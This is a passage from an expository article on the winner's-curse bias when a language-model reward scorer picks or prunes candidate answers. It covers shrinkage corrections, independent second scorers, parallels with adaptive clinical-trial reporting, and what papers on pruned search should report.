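| Different scorer with partly shared errors | 0.39 | 1.83 | 0.33 |
| Same scorer, half of its error variance persistent | 0.50 | 1.92 | 0.42 |
| Same scorer, which always gives the same number | 1 | 2.34 | 0.84 |

The second row uses the average error correlation that Kohli measured among nine language models, though the models were classifying sentence pairs rather than rating answers. Using the same scorer again is a poor substitute, since even a thousand new ratings would leave the answer in the third row overrated by 0.42. In the last row, the second rating agrees exactly with the first, which might look like confirmation.

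Reward models from different developers can share errors. If the people who labelled both sets of training data preferred long or confident answers, for example, both models will overrate such answers. A check that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, such as comparing a result with a known answer or running a program on test cases, avoids this problem. Gui and colleagues had to measure correctness separately from the scores to discover that one reward model chose programs less accurately than chance.

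The Cohen–Sackrowitz formula can combine the first and second scores if their errors are independent and the program finished every candidate. It requires the runner-up's score and the size of each scorer's errors. Pruning complicates the calculation because the errors that raise a surviving candidate's final score may also have helped it survive. The Bowden–Glimm version doesn't solve this because it treats each stage as a new, independent measurement of the same quantity, whereas a partial and a final score come from the same scorer and overlapping text. A fresh score from an independent scorer remains unbiased however the program pruned.

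### Shrinking a search score

To shrink a winner's score, a developer needs the score's reliability, r, which is the share of the variance in scores that reflects quality. They can estimate r by finishing candidates on practice prompts and having people or an automatic check measure their true quality. If quality and score are on the same scale and both are measured from the prompt's average, r is the slope of the line that best predicts quality from score.

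Comparing the scorer's repeated ratings of the same text takes less work but overestimates r, because it counts persistent error as quality. If r is 0.64 and half of the error variance is persistent, two ratings by the same scorer have a correlation of 0.82. A developer who used 0.82 would shrink the average winning score from 2.34 to 1.92 instead of 1.50. If the scorer always gave the same text the same rating, the correlation would be 1 and the developer would make no correction.

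For a single answer, shrinkage can be more accurate than a fresh rating. These are the typical errors for the winner of 64 candidates when r is 0.64 and the second scorer is independent and equally reliable:

| Estimate of the winner's quality | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Its winning score | 0.98 |
| Fresh score | 0.60 |
| Winning score, shrunk | 0.48 |
| Shrunk score and fresh score combined | 0.37 |

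The last row weights the shrunk score at 61% and the fresh score at 39%, much as Carreras and Brannath combine the two stages of a trial. The advantage of the fresh score is that the developer doesn't need to know r to use it, except to set these weights.

Pruning makes it harder to know which average to shrink the winner's score towards. In the program that keeps 16 of 64 candidates at a correlation of 0.5, the survivors' final scores average 0.64, while the average over all 64 would have been 0. Shrinking the winner's score of 2.22 towards the survivors' average gives 1.65, but the correct target is the average over all 64, which gives 1.42. The program can't calculate that average from its own records because it never finished the other 48 candidates, but finishing a random sample of them would allow an estimate.

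The correction can be wrong even when it uses the right average. In the earlier comparison of pruning programs, a winning score of 2.22 corresponded to a true quality anywhere from 1.26 to 1.51, but an r estimated from unpruned candidates would correct it to 1.42 every time. The developer should therefore run the practice searches with the same pruning rule as the real search and compare the winners' scores with their measured quality.

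### What trials report

Statisticians have developed many corrections, but investigators seldom use them. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs I* (Robertson, Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues, 2021) found 145 papers on reducing the bias. *An Investigation of the Shortcomings of the CONSORT 2010 Statement* (Stevely, Dimairo and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 68 trials with planned interim analyses, most of them in prominent journals. Of the 46 that stopped early, 3 reported a correction for bias. Among 33 reports written after a trial's first interim analysis, only 9 disclosed the earlier results. In 41 of the 68 trials, the reviewers could not tell whether the investigators had departed from their plan, because the protocol was not available.

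Trials that select treatments also rarely report adjusted estimates. Robertson and colleagues found 22 multi-arm, multi-stage trials with published results, and only 2 of them reported one.

Under FDA's draft guideline E20, the main estimate of a treatment's effect should have little or no bias, and investigators should use adjusted estimates where suitable methods exist. According to the draft, choosing the treatment with the best interim result inflates its estimate, even if investigators select on an early measure that only predicts the main outcome. This warning applies directly to partial scores. After the trial, the company has to document when the interim analyses took place, what they found, what the investigators decided and whether they followed the planned rule. E20 was not among the guidelines the international council finalized at its June 2026 meeting, according to Swissmedic's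 *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*.

### What a paper on pruned search should report

Most of these requirements have a direct counterpart in search. A paper on a pruning method should give

- the number of candidates at the start, the timing of each check and the rule for dropping candidates, along with any cases in which the program departed from the rule, for example because memory ran out;
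- the partial scores of the dropped candidates as well as the survivors;
- the winner's original score beside one corrected estimate, chosen before the experiment, and the evidence that any second scorer makes different errors;
- the results of best-of-N and random pruning with the same computation; and
- the final scores and correctness of a random sample of dropped candidates that the model went on to finish.

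The best way to draw that last sample depends on which kind of false pruning the researcher wants to measure. Finishing one randomly chosen dropped candidate per prompt adds about 3% to the tokens in the program that keeps 16 of 64 after a quarter of the text. Suppose 10% of these sampled candidates are correct, compared with 40% of the survivors. The program then drops about 4.8 correct candidates per prompt and keeps 6.4, which is a false-alarm rate of 43%.

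Finishing one dropped candidate per prompt isn't enough to measure how often the program loses the top scorer, because the top scorer may be among the 47 still unfinished. The researcher has to finish all the dropped candidates on some of the prompts. Doing so on 50 randomly chosen prompts out of 1,000 adds about 6% to the tokens and measures a loss rate of 29% to within about 13 percentage points. Using 200 prompts halves the margin of error but raises the added tokens to 26%.
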